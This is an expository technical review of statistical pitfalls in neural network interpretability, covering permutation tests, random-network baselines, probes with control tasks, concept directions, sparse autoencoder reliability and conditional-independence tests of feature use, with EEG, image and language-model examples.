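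Although there are $2r+1$ alignments, $B/(2r+1)$ is not a valid *p*-value, because neighbouring alignments give almost the same correlation. Yuan and Shou prove that $B/(r+1)$ is valid if the statistical properties of one series don't change over time. To reach 0.05, $r$ must be at least 19, and with $r = 19$ the true alignment must give a stronger correlation than all 38 others. In practice, $r$ should cover many window lengths, because sliding a 441-point window by 19 points hardly changes its contents.

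Slow drift, which is common in EEG, breaks that condition. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* (2026) used 30-second windows that started five seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared 25 seconds of data. The researchers tested their correlations with circular shifts and excluded shifts of less than a minute because these would have been too similar to the true alignment. They caution that the test is only approximate, since drift over the session creates a jump where the end of the recording joins its start.

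An untrained network can pass all of these tests, because its activations depend on the brain signal and their correlation with band power therefore isn't due to chance. So a permutation test can't replace a comparison with an untrained network.

### The bias of averaged absolute correlations

Chance correlations are as often negative as positive, so a signed average over many filters tends towards zero. An average of absolute values does not. If the chance correlations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected absolute value is

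$$\mathbb{E}|r| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

With 1,000 effective samples, the absolute correlations for a layer unrelated to alpha power will average about 0.025. Adding filters or participants makes this average more stable but doesn't reduce it. The bias nearly disappears for strong correlations, because chance rarely changes their sign.

Subtracting an untrained map cancels the bias only if both networks have the same chance level. Training might make activations smoother, for instance by making the filters less sensitive to fast rhythms. If the trained activations had 100 effective samples and the untrained ones 1,000, the averages would be 0.080 and 0.025, and subtraction would leave a difference of 0.055 even if neither network's activations were related to the feature. Researchers can check for this by shifting the band-power series and recomputing both maps, which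 shows how large the averages are when there is no relation.

Another way to avoid estimating the effective sample size is to treat each participant's difference as one observation. If all 14 differences at an electrode were positive, the two-sided p-value would be $2 \times (1/2)^{14}$, or about 0.0001. But smoother activations could still inflate the difference in every participant.

### Many comparisons and held-out data

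A layer with 100 filters, 128 electrodes and three bands gives 38,400 correlations. If none of them were real, about 1,920 would still be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold for *r* from about 0.06 to 0.15. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring electrodes pick up many of the same sources. A permutation test can account for this overlap. In each shuffle, the researcher records the largest absolute correlation anywhere in the map, then sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of shuffles exceed.

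In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because a standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with the language model BERT, with all its weights replaced by random ones. Some summaries of its activations on 300 film-review sentences correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. These correlations were weak, and correcting for multiple comparisons should remove them.

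Searching for the best filter causes the same problem. Among 100 unrelated filters with a chance level of 0.03, the strongest correlation will typically be nearly 0.09. Choosing the filter on one set of trials and measuring its correlation on another avoids this. Neither set should include trials used to train the network. Each trial or run must go entirely into one set, because if windows from one trial are in both, the second set is almost a copy of the first.

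### Random networks that look interpretable

Random networks can produce convincing results even with methods much more elaborate than correlation. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. They compared maps from a network before and after randomizing its weights, and maps from networks trained on real and shuffled labels. The maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data (*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, 2024), so they can't show what a network learned.

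Heap and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of components, called latents, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each latent stands for one recognizable concept. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description based on example texts, then used the description to predict where the latent would be active.

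In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. They were near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random code every time it appeared. This suggests that random layers preserve enough of a word's code for a latent to respond to that word, as long as the code is consistent. Many latents in the random models responded to a single word, such as "tasks" or "small", which makes them easy to describe.

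Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with a different measure, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. This spread increased with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some latents in the trained models responded to many words with a common meaning. The autoencoders may therefore have found learned features in the trained models, even though the description scores could not show this.

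Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used single latents to identify concepts such as a text's sentiment, accuracy was 0.69 with the partly random autoencoders and 0.72 with the fully trained ones. One reason for the small gap in accuracy is that, among 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

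However, the best of these baselines was only partly random. Training could move each latent's direction away from its random start, as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 or above (an angle of at most about 37 degrees). A direction that started orthogonal to a target could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, so the autoencoder could still learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variance that one type of autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

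*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its test with 100 random networks to three probing tasks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative far better than guessing, but they didn't significantly outperform probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, significantly outperformed those on the random networks only at the middle layers. A probe can learn that "terrible" signals a bad review as long as the word has a consistent code, even in a random network. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but this probe can't separate that from what the words alone reveal.

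In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. Probes on the model's word embeddings, which are learned during training, already explained about 45% of the variance. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, probes explained 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, but a trained layer could do so just by preserving the information in the embeddings. To show that the later layers added information, researchers also have to compare the layers' output with the embeddings.

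## When a feature is spread over many units

Random baselines and corrected thresholds guard against reporting features that a network never learned. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network lacks a feature because no single unit correlates strongly with it. The feature may be spread over many units, so that a weighted sum of them correlates strongly with it even though each unit does so only weakly.

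### Ten weak correlations

Suppose ten units each have an activation equal to alpha power plus a disturbance, which stands for everything else that affects the unit, such as power in other bands. Alpha power has a standard deviation of 1. Each disturbance has a standard deviation of 3 and doesn't correlate with alpha power. Each unit's correlation with alpha power is then $1/\sqrt{1^2+3^2} \approx 0.32$, so each unit accounts for only 10% of the variance in alpha power.

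The sum of the ten units is ten times alpha power plus the sum of the disturbances. How closely this total follows alpha power depends on how the disturbances correlate with each other.

| Disturbances | Each unit's correlation with alpha power | Correlation between two units | The sum's correlation with alpha power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical in all ten units | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Independent | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
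| Always adding up to zero, every pair equally related | 0.32 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the disturbances are identical, the ten units are copies of each other, and summing them does not raise their correlation with alpha power. If the disturbances are independent, they partly cancel, and the sum of 100 such units would have a correlation of 0.96. If the disturbances always add up to zero, the sum of the ten units is exactly ten times alpha power.

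A correlation map would show 0.32 in all three cases, because it leaves out the correlations between units. Let the vector $r$ list each unit's correlation with the feature, and let the matrix $C$ contain the units' correlations with each other. If no unit is a weighted sum of the others, the best weighted sum accounts for this share of the feature's variance:

$$R^2 = r^\top C^{-1} r$$

When the units don't correlate with each other, their squared correlations with the feature add up. In the last row of the table, ten squared correlations of 0.10 add up to 1.

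### Weak units and readable band power in EEG networks

Dixen and colleagues compared separate and merged convolutions, measuring both single-unit correlations and the readout from all units together. They trained the shallow network, which had 40 convolutional filters, and a larger one, the Conformer, which adds a transformer so that the network can use information from distant moments when processing each part of the recording. In both datasets, nine people imagined movements. One dataset has 22 electrodes and four classes, and the other has 3 electrodes and two classes. The band-power features covered 8–10, 10–12, 12–16, 16–24 and 24–32 Hz.

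The correlations between single filters and band power averaged about zero, since positive and negative ones were equally common. Their standard deviation was 0.16 to 0.20 with 22 electrodes and 0.24 to 0.27 with 3. Squaring these figures shows that a typical filter accounts for about 3% to 4% of the variance with 22 electrodes and 6% to 7% with 3. Yet a linear regression on all the activations recovered 10–12 Hz power at C3, an electrode over the left motor cortex, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 in the 22-electrode data. For 8–10 Hz power at the same electrode, $R^2$ was below 0.6.

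The comparison slightly favours the regression, because the standard deviations pool all the bands and 0.8 is a favourable case. But if the correlations are roughly normally distributed, the strongest of 40 filters would typically reach only 0.4 to 0.5, which is at most a quarter of the variance. Most of the 0.8 therefore probably comes from combining filters. Dixen and colleagues report no untrained baseline, so the result doesn't show that training put the information in the filters.

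Their explanation of the difference between the datasets contradicts their description of them. They describe the first dataset as having 22 channels and the second as having 3, but attribute the lower $R^2$ in the second to its "many more channels". They also argue that spreading three channels over 40 filters lowers the correlations, but they report higher correlations for the 3-channel data. Both explanations would fit if the channel counts were swapped. They use the original counts again when discussing training times, so the mistake is probably in the explanations, but swapped labels on the results would produce the same contradiction.

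If the labels are right, the 3-electrode networks had stronger single-unit correlations but a lower $R^2$, which is consistent with the formula above. With so few electrodes, the 40 filters may largely duplicate each other, as in the first row of the table, so combining them adds little. Correlating the filters with each other would test this.

### The same information in a different arrangement

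Merging the convolutions left the accuracy and the readout of band power unchanged but rearranged the activations. Dixen and colleagues measured this by calculating the average distance between two networks' activations for the same trials. With 22 electrodes, networks of the same type trained on different parts of the data were close together, while the merged and separate versions were far apart. With 3 electrodes the distances were much smaller.

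Two networks can have different activations even when the same features can be read from both. Suppose one network has a unit for alpha power and a unit for beta power, and another has a unit for their sum and a unit for their difference. If the two powers are independent and equally variable, the correlations with alpha power are 1 and 0 for the first network's units and 0.71 for both of the second's. Regression recovers alpha power perfectly from either network. Multiplying one unit's activations by ten would change the distances between trials but not the correlations or how well regression recovers alpha power.

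However, the distances may exaggerate the difference. Dixen and colleagues flattened each network's activations into a list and seem to have compared the lists directly. If so, two networks with identical filters in a different order would look far apart. The usual form of this analysis avoids the problem by finding which trials lie close together within each network, then comparing those groupings between networks.

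### Linear probes and what the probe contributes

The regression in the EEG study is a linear probe, which predicts the feature $x$ from $m$ activations as

$$\hat{x} = w_1 a_1 + \dots + w_m a_m + b$$

With a single unit, a linear probe's $R^2$ is the square of Pearson's *r*. Each additional weight makes the probe more sensitive to spread-out features but also lets it fit more chance patterns. If the $m$ activations are unrelated to the feature, the expected $R^2$ on the $n$ trials used for fitting is $m/(n-1)$, so 400 activations and 1,000 independent trials yield about 0.40. On new trials, the same probe would predict no better than guessing the feature's average.

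Testing on held-out trials doesn't show whether the layer or the probe computes the feature. Suppose a layer only passes on the alpha oscillation $u$ and a copy $v$ shifted by a quarter of a cycle. No weighted sum of the two follows alpha power, so a linear probe can't recover it. But a probe with a hidden layer can learn to compute $u^2+v^2$, and will then predict alpha power almost perfectly on new data. The researcher would wrongly credit the layer with the probe's calculation.

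Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do without relying on the representation. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations in ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

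| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one can memorize nearly anything, and even the linear probe memorized a good deal. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identity being easier to read there.

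*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, so the task doesn't resemble language and rewards pure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe. The number of bits stayed stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy did not. Control tasks are still used. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for parts of speech, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

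EEG has no vocabulary, so the method doesn't transfer directly. A random number for each trial would be useless as a control because no trial recurs in the test data, but the same people do recur. Average alpha power differs from person to person, so a probe could predict some of it from activations that only identify the person. Dixen and colleagues mixed trials from all nine people, so their $R^2$ may include some of this effect. A suitable control task would give each person a random number, test how well a probe predicts it on new trials, and repeat this with many sets of numbers. Subtracting each person's average band power and average activations before fitting the probe is simpler and removes the shortcut.

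### Directions in activation space

Activation space has one axis per unit, so a probe's weights define a direction in it. If the target is something people recognize, such as a plaster in a photograph of skin, researchers call the direction a concept activation vector. They usually find it by training a linear classifier to separate the activations for inputs that contain the concept from the activations for inputs that don't.

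Such a classifier has the weakness of all weight vectors: it also cancels noise, so its direction needn't be the one in which the concept moves the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore recommend the pattern, which they calculate by regressing each unit on the concept instead of the concept on all the units. Its entry for unit $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_j, x)}{\sigma_x^2} = r_j\,\frac{\sigma_{a_j}}{\sigma_x}$$

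Here $r_j$ is the unit's ordinary correlation with the feature. Multiplying each unit's correlation by its standard deviation therefore gives a direction in activation space. For the ten units above, each entry is $0.32 \times 3.16 = 1$, which matches the coefficient of alpha power in each unit. The weak correlations are a poor guide to how well the feature can be read from the whole layer, but once rescaled they describe exactly how the layer's activations shift when alpha power rises.

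For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the average activations when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. Computing it requires no tuning. Scaling up a unit's activations increases its entry in the pattern by the same factor, whereas a classifier's weight on that unit shrinks.

Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction, patterns and classifier weights, in image networks. They stamped a time on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, brightened some hand X-rays in another dataset, and generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single body part. They could produce the same image with and without the concept, so they knew how it changed the activations. The patterns were closer to this true change than the weights were, in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets. The weights were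 better for detecting the concept, which is what training had optimized them for.

The choice between patterns and classifier weights matters when researchers use a direction to test or repair a network. One test, TCAV, measures the fraction of images for which a small step along the direction would raise the output for a class. A fraction of one half indicates no consistent effect. The networks trained on cartoon birds had to use the defining body part, and TCAV detected this fully in all three network designs when it used the patterns, but in only one when it used the classifiers' weights.

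Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks with a penalty for responding along the timestamp's direction. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the explanation scores fell from 0.62 to 0.26 when the pattern supplied the direction, and to 0.54 when the best classifier did. In the other two networks, using the pattern barely lowered that share, so a more accurate direction did not reliably make the retraining work.

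Covariance can also mix concepts that occur together. If timestamps appear only on images of melanomas, the average activations with and without a timestamp differ partly because of the melanomas, so the pattern for timestamps also reflects melanoma. A correlation map for alpha power picks up units that follow beta power for the same reason. This was largely not a problem for the cartoon birds, because their other body parts varied at random. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work.

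### Matching units to properties of text

In language models, the input feature can be any property of the text that a rule can determine, such as whether a passage is in French. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 such properties in seven Pythia models. They restricted each probe to at most $k$ units and varied $k$. If the probe is accurate with $k=1$, one unit follows the property closely. If accuracy rises steeply with $k$, the property is spread over several units or consists of several parts.

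They found both. Some units in the middle layers responded almost exclusively to French, and setting one of them to zero in the smallest model increased the model's prediction error on French text by 8%. The phrase "social security" had no such unit. Three units in one early layer responded to it, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three units' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data. The unrelated phrases differ from unit to unit, so they seldom raise all three activations at once, like the independent disturbances in the example.

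A good score can also depend on which texts a researcher includes. One unit seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.) But titles accounted for less than half of the unit's activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the random comparison text to lower the score.

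Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this spreading by giving each property its own latent. The best-documented test uses a word's first letter, which is unambiguous. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active for most words beginning with S but inactive for "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected its first letter.

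Another latent, active only for variants of "short", supplied the "starts with S" information instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's direction for S about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about the same amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the letter. They call this absorption. Training penalizes an autoencoder for each active latent, and one latent that covers both "short" and "starts with S" incurs a lower penalty than two. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and no autoencoder's single latents matched the linear probes.

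A correlation would hardly reveal the gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 words begin with S, and a latent is active for 90 of them and for nothing else. Its correlation with the property is 0.94, whether the ten words it misses are random or are all occurrences of "short". To distinguish these cases, researchers have to look at which words the latent misses as well as the coefficient.

### How reliable are the matches?

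*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) looked for such misses without choosing a property in advance. A language model wrote ten new texts resembling those that activated a latent, and the researchers counted how many also activated it. Of 1,347 latents with accurate descriptions, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged the texts that failed to activate a latent to be nearly as similar to the originals as genuine examples were. Most of these latents therefore did well, but the researchers had already excluded about four fifths of their sample because those latents were too rarely active or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Larger autoencoders did worse on average.

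Nobody knows the full list of features that an autoencoder should find in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from latents that mostly don't correspond to the features that produced those activations.

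Retraining with a different random seed is an easy way to check how well a latent matches its description. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), descriptions predict a latent's activity better when the latent is stable across seeds. Of the descriptions for unstable latents, 39% mention a "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions are more often about phrases and the use of words in context.

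Matches with abstract properties have held up worst when tested. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between texts with step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. The average difference was 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, depending on the model and dataset. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, that equals a correlation of about 0.32 to 0.46 with the presence of reasoning. They then took texts without reasoning and inserted a few words that strongly activated a latent, such as "wait" or "let". This made 45% to 90% of the latents more active, depending on the setting, though these figures include small effects.

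Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining latents by having another language model search for counterexamples. The model wrote texts that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and rephrased reasoning so that the latent no longer activated. None of the 248 passed. The test was strict, since the search could run for ten rounds and even a good detector may fail under such a persistent search. But a latent that activates on "Let's break down" in a text without reasoning isn't a reliable sign of reasoning.

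Ma and colleagues also suggest why autoencoders might favour such cues. Suppose reasoning always moves the activations by 1 along one direction, because of a stock phrase, and by a total distance of about 1 across 100 other directions, in proportions that vary with the content. The typical movement along each of those 100 directions is then only 0.1. A common sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the stock phrase keeps a coefficient of 0.8, while at most about 5% of the squared size of the varied part survives. The calculation is idealized, and they present it as motivation for their tests. They also note that information about reasoning may be distributed over many latents, which a search for one matching latent would miss.

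## Testing for features that correlate only through the class

Latents that respond to "wait" or "let" correlate with reasoning because texts with reasoning contain more of those words. The same can happen in any classifier. If two features differ between the classes, the activations of a network that uses only one of them correlate with both.

Reimers (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Understanding Deep Learning*, gives an example from American football, where linemen are heavier and slower than wide receivers. The thesis lists the weights and 40-yard sprint times of ten players of each kind, and one of its classifiers tells the two kinds apart using only weight. Across all 20 players, weight correlates with sprint time at 0.94, so the classifier's output also correlates strongly with speed, even though speed is not one of its inputs. Among players of the same kind, the correlation between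 weight and sprint time is −0.01.

To get the second figure, we subtract the average for the player's position from each weight and each time, then correlate what is left. Statisticians call this a partial correlation. With two classes coded as numbers, we can also calculate it from the ordinary correlations between a feature $x$, an activation $a$ and the label $y$:

$$r_{xa\cdot y} = \frac{r_{xa} - r_{xy}\,r_{ya}}{\sqrt{1-r_{xy}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{ya}^2}}$$

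The numerator subtracts $r_{xy}\,r_{ya}$, the correlation that the class alone would produce. In the earlier example, with label correlations of −0.40 for alpha power and 0.80 for the activation, this product was −0.32. A feature-activation correlation of −0.50 would give a partial correlation of −0.33. With four classes, one number can't code the label, so we must subtract the class averages.

### One filter and seven patterns

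Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, tried this on a network simple enough to check by looking at its weights. They generated 10,000 training images, each showing a box or a cross. Dark pixels were 0 and light ones 0.9, plus random noise of up to 0.1. The network had one 3 × 2 convolutional filter, and its output was the filter's strongest response anywhere in the image. It could therefore detect only one small pattern, but it classified every test image correctly.

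Seven patterns of that size appear in every box and in no cross, so any one of them would have been enough to tell the classes apart. For each pattern, the researchers used the strength of its best match in the image as the input feature. The squared correlations with the output ranged from 0.978 to 1.000, so all seven patterns seemed to matter. Within the classes, only the pattern that matched the filter's weights correlated significantly with the output (p = 0.000); the p-values for the other six were between 0.384 and 0.980.

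We would expect correlations this high if the class accounted for about 99% of the variance in both the feature and the output, since 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. The within-class test uses the remaining 1%, which is pixel noise. Only noise in the pixels that the filter responds to changes the output. The example is unusually favourable because the noise is independent across pixels.

### The causal argument

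The researchers justify the test with a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. The class influences the training examples, which determine the weights, and the weights help determine the output. The class also influences the features of each new example, which are the feature being tested, $X$, and all the features independent of it, some of which affect the output. It is unknown whether an arrow also runs from $X$ to the output.

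1. By the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common-cause principle, if two quantities are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or a third causes both.
2. The output can't cause the feature, because the network computes the output from an input that already has the feature.
3. A common cause could link them through the training examples and the weights, or through the other features. In the graph, both routes start at the class.
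4. Among examples of one class, the class doesn't vary, so neither route can make the feature and the output dependent.
5. Any dependence that remains within the class must come from an arrow from $X$ to the output.

The test checks whether the feature and the output are conditionally independent given the label, meaning that within each class, knowing the feature's value does not help predict the output. It requires only the features, labels and outputs, not the network's weights. A single trained network has the same weights for every example, so the route through training cannot make the output vary with the feature. The argument therefore depends on the route through the other features.

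### Features that correlate within a class

The graph rules out a link between $X$ and the other features within a class, but real features are often linked. In the thesis, Reimers takes the red value of a pixel as $X$ and counts its green and blue values among the independent features, because none of the three is calculated from the others. Reimers concludes that no hidden confounder links them. But brighter light raises all three values in images of every class, so the output of a network that used only the green value would be statistically dependent on the red value within each class.

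Reimers acknowledges a similar problem with the height and volume of objects. If a classifier uses volume, the test will also indicate that it uses height. The thesis suggests testing the part of the height that volume doesn't predict, $h - \mathbb{E}(h \mid v)$. If alpha and beta power in EEG correlate at 0.50 within the classes, a unit that computes beta power exactly has a within-class correlation of 0.50 with alpha power. The same correction can be made here, and subtracting the part of alpha power that beta power predicts brings the unit's correlation to zero. But researchers can correct only for alternative features they have thought of and measured.

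Wrong labels cause a related problem, because conditioning on the recorded class doesn't fully remove the effect of the actual movement. Suppose two movements are equally common, and that the fall in alpha power and a unit's activation both depend on the movement but are otherwise unrelated. Suppose also that, for each quantity, the averages for the two movements differ by 1 and the standard deviation within each movement is 0.5. The overall correlation is then 0.50, and the correlation within each actual movement is zero. If 10% of the labels are wrong, each recorded class contains both movements, and the correlation within it is 0.09/0.34 ≈ 0.26, which would be clearly significant with 160 independent trials.

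A significant result therefore shows that the network responds to the feature or to something that varies with it within the recorded classes. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) write in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* that the test can detect that information in the feature reaches the output, but not that changing the feature would change the output.

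### Why a used feature can appear unused

The test completely misses the suppressor in the two-channel linear model. The model depends on this feature, but the feature's covariance with the output is zero within each class and overall. If the data are normally distributed, zero covariance means independence, so neither more trials nor a better test would help. Reimers mentions effects that cancel out as one case where the causal assumptions fail.

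The test also can't detect anything if the output doesn't vary within a class. If a network gives every left-hand trial a probability of almost exactly 1, its output is nearly constant across those trials, whatever features it used. The logits, which are the class scores before conversion to probabilities, usually vary more, as do hidden activations.

Even when the test detects a feature, it can't identify the form in which the network uses it. Alpha power and its logarithm contain the same information, so a test for any kind of dependence can't distinguish them. Reimers, Runge and Denzler argue against trying to make such distinctions, because a network that computes some function of $x^3$ could equally be said to use $x$ or $x^3$. Partial correlation can be stronger for one form because it measures only linear relations, but a stronger correlation doesn't prove that the network computes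 that form.

### Object positions and bird markings

Reimers, Runge and Denzler then tested two networks, ML-GCN and SRN, that recognize 80 kinds of object in the MS COCO collection of photographs. They used the RCoT test, which can detect nonlinear relations, and counted a feature as relevant if p was below 0.001. The table shows how many object classes each feature was relevant for.

| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
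|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |

ML-GCN's training included randomly mirrored images, which probably explains why horizontal position mattered so little. The researchers preferred ML-GCN because position was relevant to fewer classes. However, objects low in a photograph are often closer to the camera and so look larger. Since area was relevant to almost every class, some of the results for vertical position may reflect area instead. The counts also don't show how strongly the output depends on position in any class.

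Area was not relevant to ML-GCN's output for sheep, elephants, bears, giraffes, kites, toasters and hairdryers. The researchers suggest that the network may recognize toasters and hairdryers from their surroundings, but small samples could explain these two results even if the network works the same way for them as for other objects. Toasters and hairdryers each appear in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 per object. With 75 images, even a simple linear correlation would have to exceed about 0.37 to reach p < 0.001.

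The bird experiment has the same weakness. A classifier distinguished white-throated sparrows from white-crowned sparrows. White-throated sparrows have a white throat patch and yellow markings near the eyes. The researchers tested the area and colour of both markings on all 120 available photographs, and the p-values ranged from 0.330 to 0.446. They concluded that the classifier used neither marking, and found this unsurprising because networks often rely on features that people find hard to interpret.

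The area of a marking varies only among the birds that have it, so if half of the photographs show white-throated sparrows, only those 60 images can reveal whether the area matters. A linear test on 60 images has an 80% chance of detecting a within-class correlation of about 0.35 and would often miss weaker ones. The classifier could therefore have made considerable use of either marking without the test detecting it. The standard version of RCoT is also less suitable for small samples. *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) follows a recommendation to use a slower, shuffling-based version when there are fewer than 500 examples.

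### A reversal for skin lesions

Dermatologists use asymmetry to help recognize melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In the 2020 study, the number of axes about which a lesion was nearly symmetric seemed to matter for a classifier's seborrheic keratosis score (p = 0.022), which is for a harmless growth, but not for its melanoma score (p = 0.632).

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) found the opposite with a larger dataset. They trained nine melanoma models and six seborrheic keratosis models using the same general method as the earlier classifier, and tested them on 10,015 images. They counted a feature as used if at least two of three tests were significant at the 1% level. All nine melanoma models used asymmetry, and none of the seborrheic keratosis models did.

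The earlier positive result was weak evidence, because two tests at the 5% level have almost a 10% chance of producing at least one false positive. The non-significant result for melanoma was also weak evidence that the classifier ignored symmetry. In a sample as large as 10,015 images, even a within-class correlation of 0.03 is significant at the 1% level, although it accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance. Researchers should therefore report the size of the correlation as well as the p-value.

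### When tests disagree

The three tests in the 2021 study were partial correlation, a test of whether the feature helps a decision tree predict the output, and a kernel test. The kernel test checks whether examples with similar feature values also have similar outputs, so it can detect many kinds of nonlinear relationship.

To estimate how often the tests wrongly find that a model uses a feature, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues tried four features that should be nearly irrelevant: the lesion's orientation, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's number in the archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigned to the lesion's outline. With 23 model outputs, this gave 92 combinations. They report that the majority vote found the feature to be used in two combinations, both involving the image number, but their detailed results contain a third, for random symmetry.

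The individual tests differed more. Partial correlation was significant in 1 of the 92 combinations, the decision tree in 4 and the kernel test in 12. At the 1% level, we would expect about one false positive from each. The image number has some relevance because images from the same source have consecutive numbers, but it accounts for only 5 of the kernel test's 12 significant results.

The way the researchers removed the effect of the class may explain some of the others. They subtracted each class's average, which leaves differences in spread between the classes. Suppose both the feature and the output vary more among melanomas than among other lesions. When we pool the classes, large deviations in the feature then tend to occur with large deviations in the output, even if the two are unrelated within each class. A kernel test can detect this, but partial correlation doesn't. A year later,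 Penzel, Reimers and colleagues avoided the problem in their version of the kernel test by shuffling values only among examples of the same class.

Differences in spread may also affect the result for dermoscopic structures, such as small cysts and networks of pigment. The kernel test found that 20 of the 23 outputs depended on the number of different structures in a lesion, while partial correlation found 4. The researchers concluded that these structures make lesions harder to classify without favouring any diagnosis. That is possible, but their test can't distinguish this effect from a difference in spread between the classes.

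The majority vote also indicated that 20 of the 23 outputs used the patient's age and 22 used the coloured patches visible next to some lesions. The patches come from a study of moles in children, and every image with a patch shows a benign lesion. Over 9,000 of the 10,000 images in this test came from that study. The result is a good reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't identify the patches as the cause, because a network that recognized children's skin, or something about how the study took its photographs, could also appear to use them.

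Penzel, Reimers and colleagues cite Shah and Peters's proof that no general test of conditional independence can control false positives for all continuous distributions. This limit matters if the label is continuous, such as grip force. If the label has a few distinct classes, shuffling within each class gives valid p-values as long as the examples are independent.

### Changes during training

Penzel, Reimers and colleagues repeated the test throughout training to see when networks begin or stop using a feature. In their simplest task, each example had 100 input numbers, only two of which helped determine the class. According to the test, the network used 26% of the inputs at the start of training and only the two relevant ones after 45 passes through the data.

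The initial 26% may not have been a mistake, because even a network with random weights responds to its inputs. The within-class test removes correlations that arise through the class, but it can't replace an untrained baseline, which shows the correlations that were present before training.

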